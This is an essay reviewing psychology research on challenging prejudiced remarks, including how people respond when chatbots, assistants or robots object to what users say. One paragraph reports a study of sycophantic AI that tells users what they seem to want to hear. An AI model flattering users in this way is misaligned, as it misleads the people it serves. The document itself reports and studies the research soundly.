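People who challenge a prejudiced remark often expect a worse reaction than they get. Kroeper tested this in settings where prejudice seems socially acceptable, which earlier experiments had left out. In the first of three studies, 1,591 students predicted how they would react if someone challenged them for a prejudiced remark. Kroeper varied how acceptable they believed such remarks to be. When students thought prejudice was widely accepted, they expected to feel less guilty and more angry, to be less inclined to correct themselves, and to be more dismissive and hostile.

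In the other two studies, with 393 and 318 students, some participants received a real challenge after giving a biased response. Compared with unchallenged students, they rated their own stereotyping as more offensive, felt guiltier, wanted more strongly to correct themselves and used fewer stereotypes afterwards. These reactions appeared regardless of how acceptable the prejudice was supposed to be, which is some evidence that a challenge can work even where most people don't already disapprove of prejudice.

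The comparison is limited because one group of students made the predictions and another received the challenges, so it shows that the groups differed but not that particular people misjudged themselves. The participants were also all college students. And being told that others tolerate a prejudice may influence someone less than having friends who share it.

Kroeper's results are also consistent with the evidence of social penalties for objecting. Her experiments suggest that people overestimate the risk of a defiant response, but a student who isn't defiant may still dislike the person who objected.

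In *The unexpectedly positive consequences of confronting sexism*, Mallett and Wagner (2011) studied more directly how people get on after a challenge. Women working with the researchers challenged men for sexist language, such as assuming that a nurse was a woman, and then had a second conversation with them. According to Pacific Standard's *Accusations of Sexism Spur Greater Sensitivity*, the second conversation went just as well with these men as with men who had not been challenged. The challenged men tried harder to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, and they and the women ended up liking each other, although majority-group members generally expect to dislike anyone who challenges them. Kroeper notes that the challenged men also found and corrected more sexist language in a later task.

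Hildebrand adapted the same task and found a large social penalty for objecting. The setting may explain the difference. Mallett and Wagner's men were talking with the woman who had objected, and had a reason and an opportunity to make things right. Hildebrand's students received a typed message from a stranger and rated the stranger without any further conversation. Secular Woman's *How Costly is Confronting Sexist Speech?*, a blog post about the earlier experiment, points out that the experiment did not cover delayed electronic messages or anonymous exchanges. The friendlier result may therefore not apply to online arguments.

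People may also expect the worst when they confront someone about things other than prejudice. *Surprisingly Good Talk* (2024) argues that people misunderstand how others will respond to confrontation, and that this keeps them from raising problems constructively. In *The Anticipated Relational Effects of Confronting Bias (or not) in Interracial Friendships*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked Asian Americans and other Asian participants in the United States to imagine a white friend making a biased comment. Those who imagined objecting, however, expected a better friendship than those who imagined saying nothing. The study measured only the participants' expectations, so the friends might have seen things differently.

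### Saying one would object, and objecting

Many people who say they would object to prejudice stay silent when they encounter it. Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues (2023), in *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice*, measured this gap in four experiments with 1,116 participants in the United States and Hungary. Participants watched what they thought was an online game between real people. One player treated a minority player unfairly and sent the participant a prejudiced message about the minority player's group. The researchers let some participants reply and counted how many objected, while others only said whether they would have objected. The table shows the results of the first three experiments.

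| Target of the remark | Said they would object | Objected |
|---|---|---|
| Black player, United States | 58 out of 100, average rating | 29% |
| Muslim player, United States | 50 out of 100, average rating | 45% |
| Roma player, Hungary | 70% | 20% |

The first two comparisons are rough, because an average likelihood rating of 58 does not mean that 58% of people would object. The gap in the second experiment was also small enough to be due to chance. The Hungarian experiment gives the clearest result, because participants answered yes or no. They also had something to lose, since they expected to play against the prejudiced player, who could refuse to share money with them. Participants in the experiment about Muslims expected no further contact with the player, and far more of them objected. The researchers suggest that having less to lose may be one reason, although the remarks and the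 groups also differed.

People with stronger personal commitments against prejudice were more likely to say they would object, but not reliably more likely to actually object. Szekeres and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about how to respond may explain part of this gap.

People targeted by prejudice hold back from challenging it too. Jezebel's *Study Says Confronting Men About Sexism Makes Them Nicer* describes a study in which most women said they would refuse to answer sexist questions in a job interview, but none of the women who were actually asked such questions refused. Hildebrand describes a 2004 experiment by Shelton and Stewart in which a male interviewer asked women questions such as whether it was important for women to wear bras to work. Women who thought the job was prestigious and well paid had more to lose by annoying the interviewer, and they were less likely to object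 than women who thought it was a poorly paid charity job with little competition.

Targets of prejudice may also hide what they think when they are in public. Sechrist, Swim and Stangor (2004), in *When Do the Stigmatized Make Attributions to Discrimination Occurring to the Self*, found that women who had experienced discrimination were as likely as other women to blame discrimination when they answered privately. They were less likely to do so when they had to answer publicly. So if a landlord makes remarks about tenants' nationality and never hears a tenant object, the landlord cannot conclude that no tenant minded.

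Staying silent can hurt someone's reputation. Hildebrand cites research showing that people think less of someone known to care about equality if they let a prejudiced remark pass.

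## Which ways of challenging prejudice work

People who want to object to a prejudiced remark may hold back partly because they are unsure how to word it. Psychologists have described several styles of challenge and asked people which ones they expect to work. Far fewer experiments have compared how much different wordings reduce bias.

### Five styles

Chaney and Sanchez (2021), in *Prejudice confrontation styles*, developed a questionnaire that distinguishes five ways people challenge prejudice: educational, argumentative, empathetic, humorous and help-seeking. Wood and colleagues sorted the challenges in their review into these styles and quoted what experimenters said to participants.

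In an educational challenge, the challenger points out the bias or the harm it does as a matter of fact. One challenger wrote, "Generalizations about what 'all men' or 'all women' are like are sexist." An argumentative challenge is combative. For example, a challenger who mentioned being gay added, "Anyone who has a problem with it, should get over it." In an empathetic challenge, the challenger expresses sadness or hurt, as in a message about stereotypes of Muslims that began "It bothered me".

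The review contains no examples of the other two styles. A humorous challenge uses a joke or sarcasm. For example, a friend might ask the landlord, "All of them? How many flats do you own?" Someone with a help-seeking style asks another person for advice first or leaves the objection to them, which is not a direct challenge. People also combine styles, and *Flexible confronters, informative confronters, and low stakes prodders* groups people by the combinations they say they use.

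The educational category includes both giving someone a reason to think differently and calling their answer "kind of racist", which is a reproach. Research that uses these categories therefore cannot show whether reasons work better than reproach.

"Empathy" is ambiguous too. On the questionnaire it refers to the challenger's own hurt feelings, while in studies of social media it means messages about the pain of the people under attack. A challenger can also show empathy for the person who made the remark, for example by admitting to the same habit. Wood and colleagues classify such challenges as "other".

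### What people expect to work

When Chaney and Sanchez tested their questionnaire, people thought that educational, argumentative and empathetic challenges were more likely to change someone's future behaviour than humorous or help-seeking ones. Wood and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which people expected humorous and serious challenges to work equally well. Both studies measured opinions about effectiveness, and people's preferences can be a poor guide to what works. People prefer less hostile challenges, for instance, but hostility did not make a challenge less effective in the 2006 photograph experiments.

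Activists often distinguish calling someone out, which means shaming them in public, from calling them in, which means raising the matter privately and with compassion. In a 2021 study by Woods and Ruscher, participants who imagined such conversations thought the two styles would be about equally effective. They expected calling in to work partly because it makes the challenger's motives look better, and the style mattered more to them than whether the conversation was public or private. Because the conversations were imagined, the study did not measure how people respond to being challenged.

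People targeted by prejudice may value a challenge for reasons other than its effect on the speaker. *What Black People Value When White People Confront Prejudice*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a study in which 242 Black participants rated the quality of challenges written by white participants and how much they appreciated them. A challenge could score well on both ratings because it shows support, even if it has no effect on the speaker.

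### Why the pooled comparison settles little

Wood and colleagues found no significant difference between styles in how much they reduced bias. The table shows their estimates.

| Style | Effect sizes | Average | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational only | 62 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| Argumentative | 7 | 0.43 | 0.12 to 0.74 |
| Empathetic | 10 | 0.35 | −0.18 to 0.88 |
| Other | 12 | 0.44 | 0.19 to 0.69 |
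| Humorous or help-seeking | 0 | – | – |

Nearly every challenge in the review had an educational part, so these results mostly compare an educational challenge alone with an educational challenge that had something added. They suggest that adding hostility or hurt feelings does not help much. Style may still make a difference, because the results cannot show how well an angry or emotional message would work without any explanation.

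The estimate for empathy is especially uncertain. Most of its results come from Munger's Twitter experiment, in which he challenged openly abusive users in public and followed them for a long time. Any of these features could explain why the average for empathy is lower than the average for students who read an educational message and repeated a task minutes later. The two reviewers who sorted the challenges also disagreed most often about whether a message counted as empathetic.

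The same problem affects the comparison between public and private challenges. The average was 0.30 for public challenges and 0.56 for private ones, a difference that was not significant. But the public results come from only three studies, and just one of them concerns a purely educational challenge, compared with 61 of the private results.

### Experiments that change the wording

A better test is to vary the wording within one experiment. In *Politeness strategies in confrontations of prejudice*, Lewis and Yoshimura (2017) challenged participants' prejudiced responses about Native Americans with messages that varied in politeness and directness. Direct challenges that explained why the response seemed prejudiced were generally the most effective. They reduced both prejudiced responses and self-reported prejudice, although challenges in general have barely changed reported beliefs. The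 ranking is uncertain, however, because the 103 participants were divided among several messages.

Politeness mattered more for how participants judged the challenger. One message softened the objection with "I know I do that without thinking about it sometimes too." Participants rated challengers better when they found the challenge friendlier, though liking the challenger may also have made the challenge seem friendlier. Still, the two findings suggest that a challenger can be both clear and kind. A friend could tell the landlord, "I've made that kind of assumption too, but it's unfair to judge this tenant by what other people did."

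A study by Burns and Monteith (2019) is part of the evidence that stressing social disapproval does not make a challenge more effective. It tested different reasons for avoiding bias, using automated feedback after a computer task. According to Wood and colleagues, one version warned participants about their reputation: "People are not going to like you, they may not hire you". Another appealed to their values, calling racial bias unfortunate "among people who strive for social justice" and telling them they could choose to be more open-minded.

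In 2018, Parker and colleagues gave people evidence of their own gender bias. Weinstein, Legate and colleagues, in *The Role of Perceived Autonomy-Supportive Communications for Motivating Prejudice Reduction*, report that this made participants more concerned to manage their bias in future, but also tended to make them defensive. Both reactions are plausible under the VIDOCC model, because evidence makes it harder to deny that a challenge is valid but can also feel like proof of a bad character. Weinstein and colleagues suggest that explaining how common such biases are, and what causes them, might make the evidence less threatening.

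Stone and colleagues (2011) examined another way to limit defensiveness when the challenger belongs to the target group. The challenger first asks self-affirming questions, which invite the other person to think about their own values or good qualities, and then raises the prejudice. The pooled comparison of styles has no separate category for this approach.

### Pressure and choice

*Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht, 2011) is the best-known evidence that anti-prejudice messages can backfire. Its experiments draw on self-determination theory, which holds that people are more likely to keep up a behaviour when they value it themselves than when they feel outside pressure. A message that supports autonomy gives readers reasons and leaves the choice to them, while a controlling message tells them what they must do or what others will think of them.

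In the first experiment, 103 non-Black students at a Canadian university read one of three texts, supposedly as part of a campus initiative. The autonomy-supporting brochure emphasised choice and explained why reducing prejudice is worthwhile. The controlling brochure urged students to combat prejudice and comply with social norms. The control group read only a definition of prejudice. All the students then filled in a questionnaire measuring prejudice toward Black people.

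The second experiment, with 109 students, replaced the brochures with what looked like a survey. Some students considered statements such as "I enjoy relating to people of different groups" and wrote about why being unprejudiced was satisfying, enjoyable and important. Others considered statements such as "Prejudiced people are not well liked" and wrote about the obligation and social expectation they felt. A control group answered only unrelated questions. This time the researchers also used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people link Black and white people with positive and negative words.

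The table compares each kind of message with the control group. The effect sizes are approximate and calculated from the published statistics.

| Measure | Autonomy-supporting message | Controlling message |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, first experiment | Less prejudice, by 0.9 | More prejudice, by 0.5 |
| Questionnaire, second experiment | Less prejudice, by 0.6 | More prejudice, by 0.7 |
| Implicit test, second experiment | Less bias, by 0.6 | More bias, by 0.5 |

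These are large effects for a brochure or a few survey questions. If they are accurate, telling people that society requires them to be unprejudiced is worse than telling them nothing. Legault and colleagues suggest that pressure makes people defiant, and that those people may become hostile to the group the message is meant to protect.

However, each group had only about 35 students, and two of the three increases in prejudice were barely statistically significant. The proposed explanation is also incomplete. In the first experiment, students who read the controlling brochure had almost exactly the same balance of personal and external motivation as the control group, so a change in motivation cannot explain their higher prejudice. The researchers did not measure defiance. In the second experiment, the autonomy-supporting statements also mentioned how much fun it is to meet people from other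 cultures, so pleasant thoughts about other groups, rather than a sense of choice, could have lowered the prejudice scores.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but several related studies help to test the finding. Weinstein and colleagues surveyed British police officers and staff, 1,226 in one study and 232 in another. Those who felt that their force communicated about prejudice in an autonomy-supporting way were later less hostile to spending on diversity. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not assign people to receive particular messages. People who already dislike diversity programmes may be more likely to feel pressured by any message about them.

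*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* tested the motivational part of the theory on a different topic and with a much larger sample. It compared controlling and autonomy-supporting messages among 25,718 people. The autonomy-supporting message produced only slightly more personal motivation than the controlling one, with a correlation of 0.034, and the researchers did not count the difference as meaningful. People who received no message were about as personally motivated as those who received the controlling one. People may react differently to a message that implies they are racist than to one about social distancing, but the result makes it less likely that a short text can change motivation as much as the 2011 experiments suggest.

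Legault has since compared four short anti-racism messages in two studies with about 1,500 participants in total, as Hedrih (2025) reports in *Empathy is the key to effective anti-racist messaging, new study finds*. The messages focused on empathy for targets of racism, awareness of one's own bias, action against inequality, and the social norm against racism. Participants who read the empathy message reported the most positive attitudes toward Black people in the first study and the strongest anti-racist intentions in the second. Every participant read one of the four messages, so these studies cannot show whether the message about norms made anyone more prejudiced than reading no message would have.

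The research on challenges shows little sign that they generally backfire, either. Argumentative challenges, including the warning that people might not hire the participant, reduced bias on average. Those studies mostly counted stereotyped answers, while Legault and colleagues measured attitudes, so both results could be right. Someone under pressure might speak more carefully while becoming more resentful. A campaign aimed at everyone also differs from a reply to something a person has just said. The students who read the brochures had not made a prejudiced remark, and could reasonably have resented the suggestion that they needed correcting.

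The advice to give reasons and avoid pressure is sensible and unlikely to do harm. The stronger claim, that pressure makes people more prejudiced than before, depends heavily on two small experiments.

### Empathy in replies to hate speech

Researchers have also compared different replies to real abuse. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets in English (*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, 2021). The researchers replied publicly to some of these users within a day of the tweet, from accounts that gave no sign of their owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality. A control group received no reply.

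The researchers used three kinds of message. The first appealed to empathy with lines such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The second warned of consequences by reminding users that friends and family could see the tweet. The third used humor, in the form of animal pictures with captions such as "Please stop tweeting".

Only the empathetic messages had fairly consistent effects, and these were small. Users assigned to receive one were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the original tweet, and they sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. The humorous messages and the warnings had no significant effect.

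Even the results for empathy are less secure than the paper's title suggests. After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, no individual effect was statistically significant, although a joint test across the outcomes was. Users who received an empathetic message also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly, so they may simply have tweeted less without becoming less hostile. The researchers compared each message with no reply, so the experiment is weak evidence that empathy works better than humour.

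In a follow-up with 2,102 xenophobic tweets, some of the same researchers tested three ways of getting people to see a minority's point of view (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*). Perspective-taking asks people to imagine that point of view, analogical perspective-taking asks them to compare it with a time when they were attacked themselves, and in perspective-getting they hear about someone else's experience. The researchers also tested a message that only expressed disapproval.

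Users deleted 5.1% of the tweets that received no reply, 6.6% of those that received a disapproving one and 8.7% of those that received any of the three perspective messages. The increase for the perspective messages was statistically significant, even after correction, but the increase for disapproval was not. But none of the three did significantly better than disapproval, and the analogy with the user's own experience did only slightly better than the other two.

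Over the next four weeks, the xenophobic share of users' tweets was 0.6% in the control group and 0.3% in both the disapproval and perspective-message groups, but neither difference from the control group was significant. The experiment supports the idea that a short public reply can get a hateful message taken down, but it gives little reason to think that empathy changes later behaviour more than plain disapproval does.

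Tweets that received a perspective message also got fewer likes, averaging 0.9 against 2.0 in the control group. Some of this difference may come from the deletions, because the researchers counted a deleted tweet as having no likes. If the rest is real, challenging a remark can discourage onlookers from approving of it even when its author is unmoved. Many authors were unmoved. Of their 418 replies to the researchers' accounts, 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account, and 13 were apologetic.

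Humour may deserve more attention than these experiments have given it. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years. Simple opinions without insults, even those without facts, were followed by the least hate and extremity. Sarcasm was sometimes followed by better discussion too, especially when organised extremist groups were present. The study was observational, and people may be more willing to joke or state an opinion in discussions that are already less hostile. But a sarcastic reply to a particular argument is quite different from a stock picture of an animal, so sarcasm may work even though the pictures failed.

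### Conversations without reproach

Deep canvassing is much less confrontational. Canvassers visit people at home and have a long, non-judgmental conversation in which both sides share personal stories. Broockman and Kalla tested conversations about transgender people in their 2016 paper *Durably reducing transphobia*, and in 2020 they published further experiments that included conversations about undocumented immigrants. According to Weinstein and colleagues, these conversations changed people's views compared with conversations about an unrelated topic.

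It is less clear which part of the conversation matters most. Weinstein and colleagues emphasise perspective-taking, which suggests that people need to imagine a minority's experience. Gennaro and colleagues point to a study of face-to-face conversations in which hearing stories about the minority was a main reason that prejudice fell. They expected stories to have the same effect on Twitter but did not find it. They suggest this may be because a tweet is too short to draw anyone into another person's story, whereas one sentence is enough to remind people of their own experience.

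A canvasser talking to the landlord might start by asking about the tenants who left owing rent, rather than by calling the remark unfair. After listening to the answer, they might ask whether anyone had ever judged the landlord for something other people did. They could then tell a story about a tenant from the same country who struggled to find a flat. The canvasser can do all this without agreeing with the landlord. Similarly, Weinstein and colleagues advise employers to acknowledge how people feel about examining their prejudices without endorsing the prejudices.

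Deep canvassing doesn't meet psychologists' definition of a challenge, because the canvasser expresses no dissatisfaction with what the person has said. It seems better suited to changing attitudes than a brief objection is, but it takes much more time and only works if the other person is willing to talk. It may also do little for the target of a prejudiced remark who is present. A tenant who overhears a landlord's remark, and then a patient conversation about the landlord's bad experiences, may not realise that anyone disagreed with the remark.

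## How people receive a challenge from a machine

Many of the experiments on human challenges, including Hildebrand's and Munger's, used scripted objections. Some of these still changed what people did, so a challenge can work without a face, a voice or someone composing it on the spot. But most participants believed that another person had objected, whereas someone who writes to an AI assistant knows that it is a machine.

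Hildebrand and Chaney's team excluded participants who saw through the deception, though they came closest to facing a machine challenger. Even with them included, the results would be hard to apply to assistants, because people who catch researchers in a deception may feel tricked, whereas users choose to talk to an assistant.

A few experiments gave participants openly automated feedback after a computer task, which is not much like a conversation. The participants have not said anything, and the computer reports a test result that seems to carry the authority of the researchers who designed the test. Participants cannot explain themselves or ask for evidence, and the program cannot adapt to their answer. They also expect a result, while a landlord who asks an assistant for a letter does not expect an assessment of their beliefs. These studies suggest that people can respond to a challenge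 even when no person delivers it, but they do not show how people respond when an assistant objects to something they have just told it.

### What is different about an assistant

The table lists six differences between an assistant and a typical human challenger. The likely effects are predictions from the research on people.

| Difference | Likely effect | Tested against a human challenger? |
|---|---|---|
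| It belongs to no social group | Users cannot say it is defending its own group, but it has no experience of prejudice to draw on | Only for factual corrections |
| It has no personal reputation to defend | Unclear: it cannot seem to be showing off, but objecting costs it nothing | No |
| Nobody else is listening | Less embarrassment, but also less pressure to comply | Only for factual corrections |
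| It has no relationship with the user | Less trust, and less reason to apologise or make amends | No |
| Its moral standing is doubtful | A reproach may seem out of place | Yes, for how appropriate the challenge seems |
| The user came for help | An objection may seem like an interruption | No |

People do not always see assistants as neutral, even though assistants belong to no social group. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning reduced the effect of ChatGPT's correction by 28%, so most of the effect remained, but participants who read it argued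 back more. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A user who thinks assistants are left-wing might discount an objection to prejudice for the same reason.

The behavior of other AI systems may also affect how users see an assistant. According to *The AI Double Standard* (2024), when one AI system appears to act immorally, people think worse of other AI systems too. Users may also suspect that an objection is meant to protect the company that made the assistant, though nobody seems to have tested how this suspicion affects their response.

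Knowing that a challenge comes from a machine can make it feel slightly more threatening, even though the exchange is private. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 554 British and American participants who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. In two of the three groups, a chatbot argued against the theory. The researchers told one of these groups that they were talking to an AI, and the other that they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. They expected the AI label to make people less worried about losing face, but participants who knew they were talking to an AI felt slightly more threatened, both in their self-image (effect size 0.24) and in their freedom to decide for themselves (0.26).

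No experiment has tested whether people take an objection to prejudice better from an assistant they have used for months, but an assistant's manner can affect how a disagreement goes. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 Americans discuss topics such as gun regulation with a chatbot, which they knew was an AI. Arguing against participants' views made those views less extreme, even when the chatbot was blunt. When the chatbot also acknowledged the participant's view and asked questions, participants felt warmer towards their political opponents and were more willing to have similar conversations in future. Hruschka and Appel left out racist, sexist and homophobic views because they did not consider reducing polarization a reasonable goal there, so their results cannot show whether the same manner helps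 when the subject is prejudice.

### Objecting when the user wants something else

Mücksch, Brendel and Siems (2026), in *When Machines Stir Our Conscience*, studied unwelcome comments during an ordinary task, although the subject was fast food. Participants imagined being very hungry after a hard day and ordered burgers through an app. In the first experiment, a humanlike chatbot told some of them about the negative consequences of their choice. The researchers also showed some participants pictures of handwashing to see whether this relieved guilt.

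Among participants who did not see the pictures, the chatbot's information increased guilt, shame and similar feelings, with an effect size of about 1.1. About 52% of those who received the information changed their order, compared with 22% of those who did not. Satisfaction with the chatbot was almost the same in both groups. Among participants who saw the pictures, the information lowered satisfaction.

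In a second experiment, a point-and-click menu that gave similar information did not increase guilt. Mücksch and colleagues conclude that people respond to a humanlike chatbot partly as they would to another person. This matters because guilt plays a part in Monteith's account of how challenges work. But the menu and the chatbot were tested in separate experiments, neither of which included a human adviser. The app was also designed to give advice on healthy eating, whereas a landlord who wants a letter has not asked for advice about prejudice.

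People may also be used to assistants that agree with them. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of about 2,400 people's reactions to sycophantic AI, meaning AI that tells users what they seem to want to hear. The study's lead author, Myra Cheng, worries that people who take relationship problems to AI will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Users who come to expect agreement could be more surprised by an objection from an assistant than from a friend, but this is a guess.

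### Earlier assistants and robots that objected

Companies faced a version of this problem before assistants could hold long conversations. In 2017, journalists found that Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant often gave coy or submissive replies to sexual insults. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) recounts that more than 150,000 people signed a petition asking for the assistants to object. In 2019, UNESCO published a report named after one of Siri's replies, *I'd blush if I could*.

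Companies then made the assistants more assertive. In 2022, Unilever's beauty brand Lux released an add-on that answered sexist insults with insults. In 2024, Amazon Italia and the charity ActionAid released one that explained why an abusive comment was sexist and gave data on the harm that verbal abuse does to women.

Lima and Morisseau question the assumptions behind these changes. Companies do not publish users' conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how common the insults are. Some users may be joking or testing the machine. There is also little evidence that people who insult an assistant go on to treat women the same way. These doubts apply less to the landlord's remark, because it concerns real tenants whom the landlord may treat unfairly.

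Lima and Morisseau also doubt that users will learn from an assistant that tells them off. They predict that some will see the reply as an attempt to control them and repeat the behaviour to assert their freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Their evidence is indirect. They cite a study in which Chinese students found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising, but they cite another in which a robot's feminist behaviour reduced gender bias in boys and made the robot more credible to girls.

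They suggest milder replies, such as "This could be misinterpreted". In their view, an AI has no personal opinions, so people may accept it as neutral and become less defensive. The experiments by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Ballot and colleagues suggest that assistants cannot rely on this. The landlord may also not realise that a vague reply is an objection.

In a 2015 study cited by Kim and Korman (2022) in *Treading lightly toward behavior change*, a robot reprimanded someone for a rude comment about a teammate, and this improved how the other team members felt. In a 2019 experiment cited by *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022), people thought less of robots whose rebukes were too harsh or too mild for the offence. People could also think less of an assistant that treats a clumsy generalisation like a slur.

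### Can a machine reproach someone?

People sometimes reject criticism because of who is making it, even if they accept that it is true. Philosophers call the right to blame someone "standing". A person might lack it because they have done the same thing themselves, or because the matter is none of their business. With a machine, a more basic doubt is whether it can blame anyone at all.

*Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses a distinction by the philosopher P. F. Strawson that helps explain this doubt. When we take the participant stance towards someone, we treat them as a member of the moral community, and feelings such as resentment and gratitude are appropriate in a way they are not when we take the objective stance. Someone who takes the objective stance towards an assistant might accept a warning from it, as they would from a smoke alarm, but find it absurd for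 the assistant to be disappointed in them. The essay questions, however, whether emotions directed at machines are irrational.

Psychologists measure perceived moral agency, which is how far people think something can do right or wrong. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues, 2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities. Participants placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in general ability to plan and act, but rated their moral agency higher. They judged the highest-rated system, a self-driving Tesla, to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. These ratings are only a rough guide to whether people think an AI has the standing to challenge them, because blaming a car for a crash is different from accepting criticism from it.

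*Can AI be an ally against immoral behavior and general incivility?* (Rauber, Barros and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of human and machine challengers, with three experiments in settings such as workplace feedback and customer service failures. Participants saw AI feedback on bad behaviour as less morally grounded than human feedback. They credited the AI with less moral agency and therefore considered its feedback less appropriate. The source mattered more to people who received the feedback than to observers. A related summary, *Can chatbots be allies against prejudice and general incivility?*, reports that observers found a challenge from a chatbot just as appropriate as one from a human.

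An onlooker's approval may therefore be misleading. When a company asks people to rate sample conversations, the raters are observers, and they may like a reply that would annoy the user it was written for. However, the experiments by Rauber and colleagues measured how appropriate the feedback seemed, not whether it changed anyone. Someone who thinks a chatbot has no right to criticise them might still improve, as people who dislike a human challenger can.

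An assistant's manner may also affect how people see it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study of how a chatbot's communication style and moral judgement affect whether people attribute moral emotions and moral agency to it. Zhang, one of the researchers, says people's trust depended less on whether the chatbot sounded warm or cold than on whether its manner suited the situation. Participants had only one short interaction with the chatbot, so their views might change with longer use.

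Kim and Korman tested how a robot's wording affects responses to a racial slight. They asked 151 Americans to imagine being Alex, an older white guest at a university banquet who mistakes a Black student there to receive an award for a waiter and hands him an empty glass. Participants then watched a video of a robot responding. In the simplest version, the robot acknowledged that Alex had not meant to offend and explained who the student was. In the other two, it added either that the remark could make Alex seem prejudiced or that it could make the student feel unwelcome because he is Black.

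After the simple correction, participants who felt uncomfortable thought they were less likely to make a similar mistake again than those who felt comfortable. After the message about the student's feelings, uncomfortable participants thought they were more likely to do so than comfortable ones. Kim and Korman suggest that the discomfort was shame or regret in the first case and anger in the second, but they did not measure these emotions.

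This is weak evidence that moral criticism from a robot makes people defensive. The researchers randomly assigned the wording but not how uncomfortable it made participants, so people who disliked the moral message may already have been less willing to change. Participants were only imagining the situation and predicting their own behaviour. The experiment also had no human challenger for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have reacted the same way to another guest.

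People also complain about condescending machines outside the laboratory. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, invited Reddit users to chat with a bot after moderators had removed their toxic comments. These comments included insults and threats but not necessarily prejudice. The first version of the bot asked users why they had written the comment. Many found it condescending, particularly when it told stories or reminded them of the community's norms. About 29% of the conversations included hostility, and in 12% users reflected somewhat on their own behaviour.

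The researchers then made the bot more casual and had it start with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Hostility fell to 11%, and reflection rose to 34%. This improvement may be partly due to who agreed to take part, because only 9% of those invited accepted the broader invitation, against 20% for the first. Neither version produced a detectable change in toxic behaviour over the following month. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer assistants might hold better conversations, but a pleasant conversation would still be poor evidence that the user had changed.

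People may accept moral guidance more readily when it helps them with something they are already trying to do. Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, ran an experiment with 160 people, some of whom chatted with a simulated disabled character while an AI coach privately suggested what to say. Participants said inclusive suggestions helped keep the conversation respectful, and they often rejected biased ones. However, the coach was advising them on what to say next, not criticising what they had already said. The paper also cites earlier research in which disabled people found AI models' explanations of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, "cold, calculated, and condescending". An assistant can therefore annoy the people it is trying to defend as well as those it criticises.

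### Reproach and factual correction

A machine's doubtful moral standing may matter less when it only corrects a factual error. If the assistant tells the landlord that 91% of tenants from a country paid on time, the landlord can check the figure, whoever supplied it. If it says that the remark was prejudiced, the landlord has to accept a moral judgement in order to agree. A plausible hypothesis is that machines are worse placed than people to reproach someone, but no worse placed to correct a factual error.

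The strongest support for the second half of this hypothesis comes from *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it with evidence. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and also varied whether the model sounded human. Participants became less confident in their beliefs, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

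In the group that was supposedly talking to an expert, 45% later described the other party in terms that implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. In an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin cautions that the source did not limit the effect in this setting but could matter in others.

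In an experiment on Covid-19 by Ballot and colleagues, belief dropped nearly twice as much when participants thought they were talking to a person as when they thought they were talking to an AI. The AI label still produced a clear drop compared with a control group that discussed something else. Participants also saw the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap.

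The two experiments used similar methods but got different results. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that the public may have become warier of AI between the two studies. Excluding 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human may also have contributed, because it may have left a more trusting group under the human label.

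A conversation about prejudice could resemble either case. "They never pay" is a claim that evidence can contradict, like the beliefs in both experiments. But the claim may be tied to the landlord's money, past experiences and politics, which could make the landlord suspicious of anyone who disagrees. And if the landlord simply dislikes people from that country, there may be no factual claim to correct.

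The hypothesis therefore needs weakening. Machines can correct facts effectively, but people sometimes discount their corrections too. The evidence that machines are at a disadvantage in reproaching people comes mainly from Rauber and colleagues, who studied how appropriate the feedback seemed, whereas the experiments on factual correction measured changes in belief. Comparing the two cannot show that an AI label weakens a reproach more than a correction, because the difference could come from the topic or from what the researchers measured.

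No published study appears to have directly tested whether attributing a challenge to an AI weakens a reproach more than a factual correction. Researchers could have participants make a prejudiced remark, then randomly assign them to receive either a correction or a reproach, with half of each group believing that it came from an AI and half that it came from a person. If the AI label weakened both equally, that would suggest a general distrust of machines. The researchers would need to measure whether participants accept that the remark was biased and how they later treat the group it concerned, as well as what they think of the challenger.

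## Experiments in which AI argues against prejudice

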